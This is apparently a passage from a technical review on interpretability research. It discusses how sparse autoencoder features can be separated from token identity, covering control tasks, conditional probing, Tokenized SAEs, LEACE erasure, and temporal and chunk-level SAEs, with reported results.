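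The correction used by Houghton and colleagues should also work here. They split the occurrences of each word into two halves, calculate the averages separately for each half, and multiply the two estimates instead of squaring one. Errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel on average. In simulations where context variance was fifty times the variance between words and classes, this method estimated a true interaction share of 0.10 as 0.1001. For dictionary features, the halves should contain different documents. Otherwise one long article about a pier could determine both estimates for "Pier", much as neighbouring sentences inflated the brain scores that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed.

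The correction can't help with tokens that occur only once. Abrahao required at least 50 occurrences, and raising the number of tokens covered from 559 to 24,403 lowered the within-token share in Pythia-410M only from 0.840 to 0.835. Individual features could be more sensitive to which tokens are covered, since some may fire only on rare ones.

Labels for syntax and topic are as imperfect here as in fMRI. Gurnee and colleagues labelled topics by the source of each text and by hand-named groups from a topic model, and acknowledge that this left many interpretable neurons uncategorised. Variance in a feature that such labels don't explain may reflect a topic they missed. Exact labels can leave much less unexplained. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), two such labels, the current token and the identity of the task, together explain most of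 the variance in activations late in a long context.

$R^2$ also works poorly for features that are nearly always zero. Gerasimov and colleagues report that stable features fire at 0.44% of positions on average and unstable ones at 0.18%. The variance of such a feature depends on very few positions, especially those where it fires most strongly. If a feature fires at strength 1 on a thousand uses of "bank" and at strength 20 on five uses of "river", the five uses of "river" account for two thirds of its total squared strength.

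A feature can also depend strongly on the token even when its token share is low. Suppose a feature fires on 10% of the uses of a group of tokens that make up 2% of the text, and nowhere else. Knowing the token rules out firing at 98% of positions, but the token share is only about 0.10. If we measure uncertainty by entropy, knowing the token removes about 55% of the uncertainty about whether the feature fires. Researchers could report both numbers.

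Averaging token shares over a dictionary, with each feature weighted by its variance, would give great influence to the features that reconstruct massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that such features dominate importance rankings and change from run to run. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that more training data helps make features reproducible, although 5 million tokens recover much of the reconstruction quality of 500 million. A token share therefore describes a feature of one trained dictionary, and retraining may replace that feature.

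The biggest advantage over fMRI is that researchers can intervene. They could take a set of contexts and a set of tokens, run the model on every combination, and record the feature's strength. Token and context would be uncorrelated by design, and the variance would split exactly into a token effect, a context effect and an interaction. For the feature that needs both "bank" and a financial text, each part would be one third. Many combinations would be odd, though, such as "We fished from the dividend", and the model might process them differently from ordinary text.

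### Control tasks

Researchers had the same problem with probes before dictionaries became popular. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. A probe can be accurate because the activations represent the property, or because the probe has memorised which words usually have that property.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels. They took the activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that use context.

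| Activations and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Layer 1, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Layer 1, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Layer 2, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network, linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on real labels and more than 20 on random ones, so its small advantage may come from memorisation. The comparison of layers is more relevant to dictionaries. Layer 2 has the highest selectivity in the table. Its accuracy alone would suggest that it adds little, because it is slightly less accurate than layer 1 and barely better than an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its selectivity is higher because word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so a probe there has to rely more on what the model has learned about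 parts of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives a word the same label in every sentence, although a word like "love" can be a noun in one and a verb in another. The best solution is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe which other tests had rated the most selective still scored 74.48% on random labels. It argues that random labels don't guarantee that the activations lack the information. This is a fair point, because a label that depends only on the word is available from any activation that identifies the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that also counts how much information it takes to describe the probe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still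 presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

The equivalent control for a token share would be to shuffle the feature's activation strengths across positions and recalculate the share. The result would show how much variance token identity appears to explain by chance.

### Conditional probing

Conditional probing is closer to variance partitioning, because it measures what activations add to a baseline. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a flaw in the usual comparison, which subtracts a baseline's score from the activation's score. Suppose an activation represents part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. Few words in running text are ambiguous, so the activation would score worse than a word vector, even though it holds information the vector lacks.

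Their solution is to train one probe on the baseline $B$ and the activation $x$ together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activation:

$$\text{Perf}([B; x]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

This has the same form as unique variance. Hewitt and colleagues measure performance by cross-entropy, so the difference in performance estimates how many bits of usable information the activation adds. Information is usable if a chosen kind of probe, here a linear one, can extract it. Without that restriction, the activation could never add information beyond the text, because the text determines the activation.

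In theory, the difference measured by conditional probing can't be negative, since a probe can ignore an input by giving it zero weight. It also can't be smaller than the difference measured by the usual method, because the joint probe receives everything the activation-only probe does. But for sentiment in ELMo's first layer, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.17 bits with conditional probing and 0.18 with the usual method. Rounding or imperfect training must account for this discrepancy, so differences of about 0.01 bits are doubtful.

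With ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in layer 1 and 0.16 in layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent decline. In the twelve-layer RoBERTa, the usual comparison suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the word vectors fades, while the information that context adds persists. Both methods gave the same trend for named entities and for sentiment.

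Houghton and colleagues controlled for word identity differently, by training a separate probe for each word. They also removed the direction that distinguishes nouns from verbs across all words. The probes still distinguished a word's noun uses from its verb uses with 94% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled.

Researchers could apply conditional probing to a single dictionary feature by testing whether it helps predict a topic once the token is known. A feature that fires on every "bank" would add nothing. A feature that fires only on the financial "bank" would add something, because it separates the word's two senses. A semantic feature that fires on both the financial "bank" and "lender" would add exactly the same amount, because it matches the previous feature on every "bank", and the token "lender" is already enough to predict the topic.

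Variance partitioning gives the same result. If "lender" is always financial, subtracting each feature's average on each token leaves the two features with identical remainders. One of them is semantic because it responds to "lender", but token identity fully predicts that response, so the subtraction removes it.

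## How can the token part be subtracted when a dictionary is trained?

Researchers can subtract a vector for the current token from each activation before the SAE encodes it, or they can give the encoder the whole activation and add the token's vector only to the reconstruction. Dooms and Wilhelm tested the second design and found that, in two small models, it improved reconstruction and reduced the number of features for single tokens. With either design, some information about the token can remain in the features.

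### Before the encoder or after the decoder

Let $v_t$ be the vector that a lookup table holds for token $t$. In the Tokenized SAE, as Dooms and Wilhelm call their design, the table affects only the reconstruction:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} + v_t.$$

A reader of Dooms and Wilhelm's forum post proposed subtracting the vector first and keeping the formula for $\hat{x}$ the same:

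$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}} - v_t) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

In both designs, the features only have to account for $x - v_t$. The reader objected to the Tokenized SAE because its encoder receives $x$ and so has to learn what the table will add.

In the small example from the first section, the activations are pairs of numbers, the token parts are (5, 1) for "bank" and (1, −1) for "the", and the second number is higher in texts about money. Without $b_{\text{pre}}$, a Tokenized SAE can reconstruct all four activations exactly with one feature, whose direction is (0, 1) and whose strength is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.25\,x_1 + 2.25)$.

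| Token and text | Activation | Table vector | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", about money | (5, 3) | (5, −1) | 4 |
| "bank", about rivers | (5, −1) | (5, −1) | 0 |
| "the", about money | (1, 0) | (1, −2) | 2 |
| "the", about rivers | (1, −2) | (1, −2) | 0 |

The encoder corrects for the token by giving the first number a weight of −0.25. This correction is exact for two tokens, but a single linear detector can probably only approximate it for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. If the encoder received $x - v_t$, the strength would equal the second number.

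The table vectors in this example differ from the token parts. For a given set of features, the squared error is lowest when

$$v_t = \mu_t - b_{\text{pre}} - W_{\text{dec}}\,\bar{z}_t,$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ holds the features' average strengths on token $t$. The table therefore learns the token part minus whatever the features contribute on average. For "bank", this is (5, 1) − 2 × (0, 1) = (5, −1), the activation in river texts. If a researcher fixed the vectors at the token parts instead, money and river texts would lie on opposite sides of zero. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the SAE would need one feature for money and another for rivers.

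Dooms and Wilhelm replied that the encoder might predict features better from the full activation, but that the proposal was worth trying. They had earlier trained SAEs whose encoders couldn't use the token directions, and found that features for names such as "Golden Gate Bridge" tended not to fire on the words of the name. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two designs.

A Tokenized SAE can still learn token features because its encoder receives the token, but training does little to encourage them. Once the table supplies a vector for "Pier", a feature for "Pier" takes up one of the $k$ active places and barely improves the reconstruction. A feature that depends on both token and context is still useful. The money feature in the example has an average strength of 2 on "bank" and 1 on "the", so token identity explains about 9% of its variance.

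### Training the table

Dooms and Wilhelm start each table vector from $a_t$, the activation that the model produces for the token when only the marker that opens every text precedes it. They keep the marker because models behave strangely without it. They chose $a_t$ over the token part because they expected it to be less noisy, but they didn't test the alternative rigorously.

An SAE often starts with its encoder set to the transpose of its decoder, so that it roughly reproduces its input from the beginning. With a full-strength table as well, it would count the token twice. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore divide the work between the two:

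$$v_t = \alpha\, a_t, \qquad W_{\text{enc}} = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{dec}}^\top.$$

Every value of $\alpha$ they tried gave better results than an SAE without a table, and 0.5 worked well throughout. They also tracked what share of the lone-token activation the table contained during training. In GPT-2 small, this share moved towards 0.6 in the middle layers and 0.5 in the later ones. In Pythia-1.4B, it moved towards 0.45 in the middle layers and 0.4 in the later ones.

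These numbers depend on the starting value, so they may not show how much of an activation belongs to the token. Training doesn't reliably find the best table by itself. Dooms and Wilhelm describe one run that drifted towards 0.3 and another, with a different start, that rose towards 0.5 and reached a lower loss.

The table also needs a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE, because training updates each vector only when its token occurs. In a dictionary of 12,288 features with 30 active at a time, the average feature fires at 0.24% of positions. The average token in GPT-2's vocabulary makes up about 0.002% of the text, so its vector gets around 120 times fewer updates. Dooms and Wilhelm first reasoned that they should multiply the learning rate by $L_0$, but found that even higher rates worked better. They settled on 0.01, up to 100 times the rate for the features. Rare tokens still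 get far fewer updates than common ones. A separate rate for each token might help, but they didn't try it.

The table adds only 3–5% to the training time, but it takes up a lot of memory. For GPT-2 small it holds 50,257 × 768 (about 39 million) numbers, twice as many as the encoder and decoder of a 12,288-feature SAE together. The table grows with the vocabulary. For Gemma-2-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and activations of 2,304 numbers, it would be nearly eight times the size of a 16,384-feature SAE. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest saving memory by keeping only the most common tokens, since the rare ones should matter least, but they hadn't measured the effect on quality.

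Tokenized SAEs also tend to have more dead features, which never fire to any useful degree. Dooms and Wilhelm found that 10–50% of the features were dead in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, and that the share fell in later layers. In the worst cases, the tokenized SAE had twice as many dead features as the same SAE without a table. They hadn't tried the known remedies, such as the extra training loss that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead features.

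### Reconstruction and speed

Dooms and Wilhelm compared SAEs of several designs, with and without a table, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE had 12,288 features and was trained on about 300 million tokens. Those with a table, called Tokenized SAEs, reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features than those without. In a further comparison of top-k SAEs with 30 active features, the table improved reconstruction at every layer from 5 to 11, and the benefit didn't visibly shrink with depth.

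In one of these comparisons, a human error left the standard SAE's table at its starting values throughout training. This should make the method look worse than it is, at least for that design.

Tokenized SAEs reached the baseline's final levels of error and added cross-entropy 6–10 times faster across the layers of GPT-2 small, which cut training to minutes on consumer hardware. Part of this speedup probably comes from their starting values, since the baseline has to learn common tokens from scratch. Measuring speed this way also exaggerates modest advantages. An SAE improves very slowly near the end of training, so a slightly better one can pass the baseline's final score long before the baseline reaches it.

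The largest model they tested was Pythia-1.4B, with 50 active features. The table below gives the added cross-entropy as a fraction of the model's original loss.

| Layer | Top-k SAE | With lookup table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, too few to converge, so some of the gap may reflect the faster start. Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the baseline catching up. The relative gain falls by almost half between layers 12 and 20, though the absolute gain is about the same. This weakly supports the worry that the table matters less in deep layers.

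### Is the gain just extra capacity?

A Tokenized SAE for GPT-2 small has 50,257 more vectors than an SAE without a table. The reader who proposed subtracting first also asked whether any SAE with that many extra vectors would improve as much.

Dooms and Wilhelm answered with an experiment on dictionary size. A Tokenized SAE with eight features per activation dimension has 6,144 features, or about 56,000 vectors including its token table. It reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 64 features per dimension, or 49,152 in all. But these SAEs were trained on only 130 million tokens, and the large ordinary one was improving slightly faster at the end of training. A bug also left the token tables untrained in some of the Tokenized SAEs.

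The reader then suggested a stricter test in which both designs have the same total number of vectors and are trained on 300 million tokens, but the Tokenized SAE gets one fewer active feature because its table vector is always active. Dooms and Wilhelm called this completely fair, but their later paper doesn't include it.

The uncounted table vector can't explain much of the gain at typical sparsity, because a 25% saving on 30 active features is seven or eight features and the table adds only one vector. The extra vector makes much more difference at very low $L_0$, where Dooms and Wilhelm report that the method consistently does well.

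Dooms and Wilhelm found that about 25% of the features in the 49,152-feature SAE resembled a table vector, with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.9. In smaller SAEs, up to 66% did. So large ordinary SAEs already use part of their capacity for something like the table. But as the reader noted, the two aren't fully interchangeable, because a table vector is either present or absent, while a feature varies in strength. Even if extra capacity explained the whole gain in reconstruction, the table would still be quicker to train, and researchers would know in advance what activates each of its vectors.

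### What the remaining features track

In Dooms and Wilhelm's lone-token test, fewer than 5% of the features in each Tokenized SAE responded to any single token. The figure for layer 8 of RES-JB was 76%, but that dictionary differs in size and training, and the two counts may use different thresholds.

A fairer comparison uses two top-k SAEs that differ only in whether they have the table. Dooms and Wilhelm measured how closely each feature's encoder weights matched the nearest lone-token activation. The similarity was much lower in the Tokenized SAE, so its encoder seems to have moved away from detecting tokens, although training did not require this.

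They also rated 20 features from each of five SAEs for complexity and consistency, without knowing which SAE a feature came from. Complexity ran from 1 for a single token to 5 for deep semantics, and consistency from 1 for no discernible pattern to 5 for no exceptions.

| SAE, layer 8 of GPT-2 small | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Standard with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
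| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| RES-JB | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The gains in complexity, 1.8 and 1.3 points, are probably too large to be due to chance, even with 20 features per SAE. But they partly follow from the scale, because removing features that score 1 raises the average whatever replaces them. RES-JB, which has no table, scored 2.5, not far below the Tokenized SAEs, so some of the improvement may come from weak baselines. Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary.

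A list of 26 features from the top-k Tokenized SAE, nearly all of them the first in the dictionary, is less encouraging. By their labels, 17 respond to parts of words or short token patterns, such as "shown that" and "found that", or "in the" followed by any token. Only one, for movie storylines, is thematic overall. Four fire too weakly to judge, and two are unexplained.

Some features outside this list look more semantic. Dooms and Wilhelm chose as a good example one that responds strongly in texts about injury, corrosion, seizures and unauthorised access to data, which have little in common except harm. They describe another feature as responding to credit and banks, but following pairs and triples of tokens. The table seems to have removed many single-token features without making most of the dictionary semantic.

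### Token sequences and larger models

If pairs of tokens take up the space freed by removing single tokens, the obvious next step is to add a table for pairs. Dooms and Wilhelm list this as future work and regard it as mostly an engineering problem. A full table for GPT-2 would need about 2.5 billion vectors, so a practical one would have to leave out nearly all pairs. They had already collected 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens for another test. A table for those is feasible, since it would need about 163 million numbers, roughly four times as many as the token table.

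Another reader suggested using features from an SAE at an earlier layer as the table's entries, since these might capture words that the model has assembled from several tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm liked the idea and added that the SAE at each successive layer could contribute to a growing pool of known features. But such a table would remove more than token identity, because a feature from an earlier layer may already depend on context. Researchers would need to check what each entry represents before calling the remainder semantic.

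Evidence from larger models is also lacking. Dooms and Wilhelm anticipated the objection that a dictionary with millions of features has enough to use some for tokens. They replied in 2024 that most researchers were still using about 25,000 features, but this doesn't answer the objection for laboratories that can pay to train larger dictionaries. They had no answer to the concern that the table might not help SAEs trained on the output of a single attention or feed-forward block. Such an output doesn't include the token's original vector, so token identity may explain less of it.

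### Erasing tokens with a linear map

Guaranteeing that token information is gone requires a more formal method. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) studied how to edit activations so that no linear classifier can predict a label from them. They proved that this holds if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the label.

A short proof shows that equal averages are enough. A linear classifier computes scores $b + Wx$, and its loss is convex in those scores, so the average loss over several cases is at least the loss at their average score. The classifier's loss on a class is therefore at least what it would be if every activation in the class were replaced by the class average. If all the averages are the same, this lower bound is the loss of a classifier that gives every activation the same scores, which can do no better than learn how common each class is.

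Subtracting the token part makes every token's average zero, so it meets this condition. It is also the smallest edit that does. Belrose and colleagues show that when the label is known, the edit with the least squared change is the residual from regressing the activation on the label, plus a constant. For token labels the regression predicts the token part, so the edited activation is

$$x' = x - \mu_t + \mu.$$

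Dooms and Wilhelm's starting vectors don't have this property, because a token's activation in isolation generally differs from its average activation in real text.

The edit requires the token's label, whereas LEACE uses only the activation and applies the same map $r(x) = Px + b$ to all tokens. To make the averages equal, $P$ must send every difference $\mu_t - \mu$ to zero. Among the maps that do this, LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least.

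For the four activations in the "bank" and "the" example, LEACE works perfectly. The difference between the two token parts is (4, 2), and the map turns out to be

$$r(x) = x - 0.5\,(x_1 - 3)\,(2, 1).$$

The map sends the two uses of "bank" to (3, 2) and (3, −2), and the two uses of "the" to (3, 1) and (3, −1). These are the context parts plus the overall mean, the same result as subtraction with the label. But if we add a third token whose average isn't on the line through the other two, the differences between token averages point in two independent directions. The map must remove both, and the activations have only two dimensions, so it sends every activation to the same point.

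Erasing a label with $k$ values can require deleting up to $k-1$ dimensions, which is a small loss when there are few values. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT by deleting 17 dimensions, while an older method deleted 360 and still left some of the information behind. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and only 768 dimensions. Its token parts almost certainly differ in every dimension, so a map that met the condition exactly would leave nothing. A researcher could delete only the directions in which tokens differ most, but would then lose the guarantee.

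Activations contain a lot of linear token information to remove. When Dooms and Wilhelm compared the last activation of a 128-token text with all the vectors in a trained table, the closest vector belonged to the right token 98% of the time in layer 5 of GPT-2 small and 88% in layer 10. With the original lone-token activations in place of the trained vectors, the closest match was right in only 35–77% of cases.

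Subtracting the token part to train an SAE also differs from erasing information inside a running model, because the SAE works on a copy of the activations and the model itself doesn't change. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of Meta's LLaMA-7B, its loss on new text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions instead had no visible effect, so the model relies heavily on part of speech.

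### What survives subtraction

Context parts can still differ between tokens in other ways when their averages are equal. In the example, the context parts are (0, 2) and (0, −2) for "bank" but (0, 1) and (0, −1) for "the". Both pairs average to zero, but the token can still be identified from the length of its context part.

Real activations show the same kind of difference. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's figures for the middle layer of BERT imply that the context part left after subtraction has an average squared length of 254 for "once" and 81 for "winked". A longer context part would suggest "once", but lengths vary too much between uses to identify the word every time.

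Subtraction can even make the token easier to identify. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, which explains the version of the method that uses labels, warns that this kind of edit can increase the information available to nonlinear methods. Suppose one number in the activation is 0 or 4 for token A and 0 or 2 for token B, with all four cases equally common. The value 0 doesn't reveal the token, so the best guess is right 75% of the time. Subtracting each token's mean leaves ±2 for A and ±1 for B, so the value now always reveals the token. The edit depends on the token, so it can add information about the token to the result. EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on activations edited this way.

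An SAE is shallow but nonlinear, because each feature fires only above a threshold. The guarantee for linear classifiers doesn't cover thresholds. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the related point that a linear score can still rank two groups correctly more often than chance when the groups' averages are equal.

Suppose "bank" is financial in nine uses out of ten, and its context part along some direction is −1 in financial text and 9 in river text, which averages to zero. If "the" always scores 0 in that direction, it scores higher than "bank" 90% of the time. A feature with strength $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 0.5)$ fires on every financial "bank" and never on "the". If the two tokens are equally common, the feature's token share is about 0.82, even though the encoder never received the token part.

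Training only weakly pushes an SAE to learn this feature. The financial uses have a squared length of 1 in that direction, compared with 81 for the river uses. Even after adjusting for how common each use is, the river uses account for nine times as much of the error as the financial uses. Subtraction therefore probably reduces the number of token features, but the size of the reduction would need to be measured, for example by calculating token shares in the finished dictionary.

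Further edits could remove some of the token information that survives subtraction. Dividing each token's context parts by their typical length would hide the difference between "once" and "winked", but not differences in the shape of their distributions. Belrose and colleagues suspect that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit can hide a label from every nonlinear method and still preserve the rest of the activation. Earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure blocked the type of classifier they were designed against but didn't work well against others.

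## Can a dictionary favour meaning without subtracting the token part?

Researchers can favour features that persist through a passage, either by rewarding an SAE when some of its features stay similar from one token to the next or by training it on averages over many tokens. Both methods leave the token part in the activations but make the SAE less likely to use features to represent it. The resulting dictionaries are better at representing topics and at matching passages that share few words. But persistence isn't the same as meaning, because a feature for legal phrasing persists through a contract even though it tracks style, and a feature for negation may fire on one word even though it tracks meaning.

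### Keeping a fifth of the dictionary steady

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, make the same complaint as Dooms and Wilhelm. They list more than 50 features for the word "the" in one layer of a public SAE. They blame the training, which treats each token as unrelated to its neighbours, although the topic of a text usually carries over from one token to the next.

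Their Temporal SAE rests on two assumptions. One is that high-level information, such as topic or intent, is nearly the same at any two tokens of a text. The other is that this information alone can roughly reconstruct an activation, with low-level information accounting for the rest. Bhalla and colleagues reserve the first fifth of the dictionary for high-level features. Let $z_t$ hold the strengths of these features at token $t$, let $\hat{x}_t^{\text{high}}$ be the reconstruction from them alone, and let $\hat{x}_t$ be the reconstruction from the whole dictionary. The loss is

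$$\|x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\text{high}}\|^2 + \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}.$$

The first two terms are those of a Matryoshka SAE with two nested groups. The third, the contrastive term, uses $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens drawn from many texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)} + \dots$$

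Here $s$ is cosine similarity, and the dots stand for the same expression with the current and previous tokens swapped. The term is low when each token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it more than they resemble those in the other pairs. Without the other pairs, features that never changed could also make the term low.

A feature that stays steady while the words change can't closely follow the current token, so the contrastive term should lower token shares without any subtraction. But this term rewards anything that is stable within a text and differs between texts, which includes language, format and writing style as well as topic. The first term also works against lowering token shares, because it trains the high-level features to reconstruct the whole activation as well as they can, and representing the current token helps them do that.

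### What Temporal SAEs learned

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features, of which 20 were active on average. They compared these SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs and with BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the top-k limit to the average over a batch. The main test used the last 20 tokens of exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. The researchers used probes to predict three properties from the features at each token: the question's subject (which they call semantics), which question the token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax).

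The Temporal SAEs did clearly better on subject and context and lost little or nothing on part of speech. The same pattern appeared in two other text collections. The contrastive term partly explains the context result, because it trains features to recognise tokens from the same text. Subject is a better test of meaning, although exam subjects also differ in form. Mathematics questions, for example, contain many symbols.

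The two groups of features were only partly separated. High-level features carried more information about subject and context than low-level ones, but both groups carried equal amounts of information about part of speech. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the nested reconstruction terms.

Reconstruction hardly suffered:

| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Interpretability score | Jumpiness, high-level | Jumpiness, low-level |
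|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Temporal | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160m | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160m | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Temporal | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.83 | – | – |

Jumpiness is a feature's largest change between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation. Across the whole dictionary, it was similar for all three designs (0.12 to 0.14), so the contrastive term seems mainly to separate steady features from jumpy ones rather than make the dictionary steadier overall. Interpretability scores didn't improve, but this is a weak objection because single-token features already score well on such tests.

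The researchers also varied the training on Pythia-160m and measured how the accuracy of probes with five features changed.

| Change to the training | Subject | Context | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each token with a random one fewer than 25 tokens back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half the dictionary high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make a tenth of the dictionary high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
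| Penalise differences between neighbours, without comparing other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The last row is good evidence that the comparison with other texts matters. The top two rows give weaker support to the idea that persistence separates meaning from syntax. Stronger pressure towards persistence raised the context score by about ten points and lowered the part-of-speech score by about as much, but the subject score barely changed. The SAE mostly got better at telling individual texts apart.

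Bhalla and colleagues tested steering by increasing the strength of about 30 features from each SAE, one at a time, while Gemma-2-2B generated text. Llama-3.3-70B graded whether each output contained the feature's concept and whether it was coherent. The Temporal SAE did better on the two criteria combined than either of two Matryoshka SAEs. At the highest strength in their examples, the Temporal feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case report, while the corresponding Matryoshka feature produced a long string of digits.

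Persistence may not explain this advantage. If the features are numbered in the order of the loss, 22 of the 29 Temporal features listed in the paper belong to the high-level fifth, compared with 15 of the 29 from the paper's own Matryoshka SAE. A Matryoshka SAE also tends to put its general features first, so the test may partly have compared general features with specific ones. One of the 22 responds to words related to "Colorado or colon", which start with the same four letters but are unrelated in meaning.

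### Encoding a passage instead of a token

Wang and colleagues' chunk-level SAEs, from September 2026, encode the average activation over a passage instead of the activation at a single token. Suppose each activation is the sum of a part that stays constant through the passage, with a variance of 1, and a part that varies independently from token to token, with a variance of 9. The constant part makes up 10% of the variance at a single token. Averaging over 32 tokens reduces the varying part's variance to 9/32, or 0.28, so the constant part's share rises to 78%.

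But token parts don't vary independently. A passage about banks repeats words like "bank" and "lender", so its average still reflects which words are common in it.

Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the averages for two neighbouring passages of 32 to 512 tokens from one document. The language model processes the passages separately, so neither average contains information taken from the other passage. The researchers trained three designs:

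- Mean-Chunk encodes $\mu_A$ and reconstructs $\mu_A$.
- Cross-Chunk encodes $\mu_A$ and predicts $\mu_B$, and the reverse.
- Joint-Chunk does both, using only half of the dictionary for the neighbour.

Cross-Chunk gains from everything the two passages share, but not from wording that doesn't help to predict the neighbouring passage. The passages share a lot. A conventional network that predicted one passage's average from the other's explained 68% of the variance.

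All the SAEs used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, a billion tokens of training text and 65,536 features, of which 128 were active on average. The comparison included a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE, both trained on single tokens. Wang and colleagues changed the original Temporal SAE formula by dividing the cosine similarities by 0.1 before taking exponentials. With 1,000 pairs, the contrastive term in each direction can then fall from 6.9 almost to zero, whereas in the original it can fall only to 5.9. Their version may therefore favour persistence much more strongly.

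### How many features were "high-level"?

To count semantic features, the researchers drew 1,000 random features from each dictionary and gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten texts that strongly activated each one. The judge applied the test from the first section by assigning one of three levels:

- Level 0: no reusable rule covers six of the texts.
- Level 1: a single surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, explains at least eight.
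- Level 2: a coherent concept is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature counted as high-level if it reached level 2 and no surface rule was enough by itself. The total included features without any clear pattern. Of Mean-Chunk's features, 34.8% were high-level, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's, a difference far too large to be explained by sampling error.

The Temporal SAE scored 16.8%, no better than BatchTopK. Either this version of the contrastive term doesn't produce more concepts, or the judge missed some of them. The judge didn't see activation values, which would have helped show where in a text a feature fired. Without them, a concept expressed by a single word is harder to notice than one that runs through the whole text, so the procedure probably suits chunk-level features better.

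Another result from Wang and colleagues is a reason for caution about the doubling. They encoded research papers from eight fields and checked how often a paper's nearest neighbours came from the same field. The figures were 66.6% for Mean-Chunk and 66.7% for BatchTopK, so having twice as many high-level features didn't help to group papers by subject. Cross-Chunk reached 70.6%.

### Retrieval and backtracking

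In the retrieval test, the researchers took a passage and searched 749 candidates of equal length for another passage from the same document. The two passages shared at most 10% of their combined vocabulary. Cross-Chunk ranked the matching passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best token-level design. Random guessing would do so 0.7% of the time.

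These codes clearly carry more than shared words. But two passages from one document also tend to share a language, layout and author, and Cross-Chunk was trained on a task very close to the test. The result would be stronger evidence about meaning if the candidates all had the same genre and format.

For the other main test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote passages featuring five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking. For each kind, Wang and colleagues picked the feature in each dictionary that best detected it, and set a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. They then had 100 held-out passages of each kind rewritten to remove cue words such as "wait" but keep the reasoning. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the rewritten backtracking passages. The features from the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%, about the rate the threshold allowed for ordinary text.

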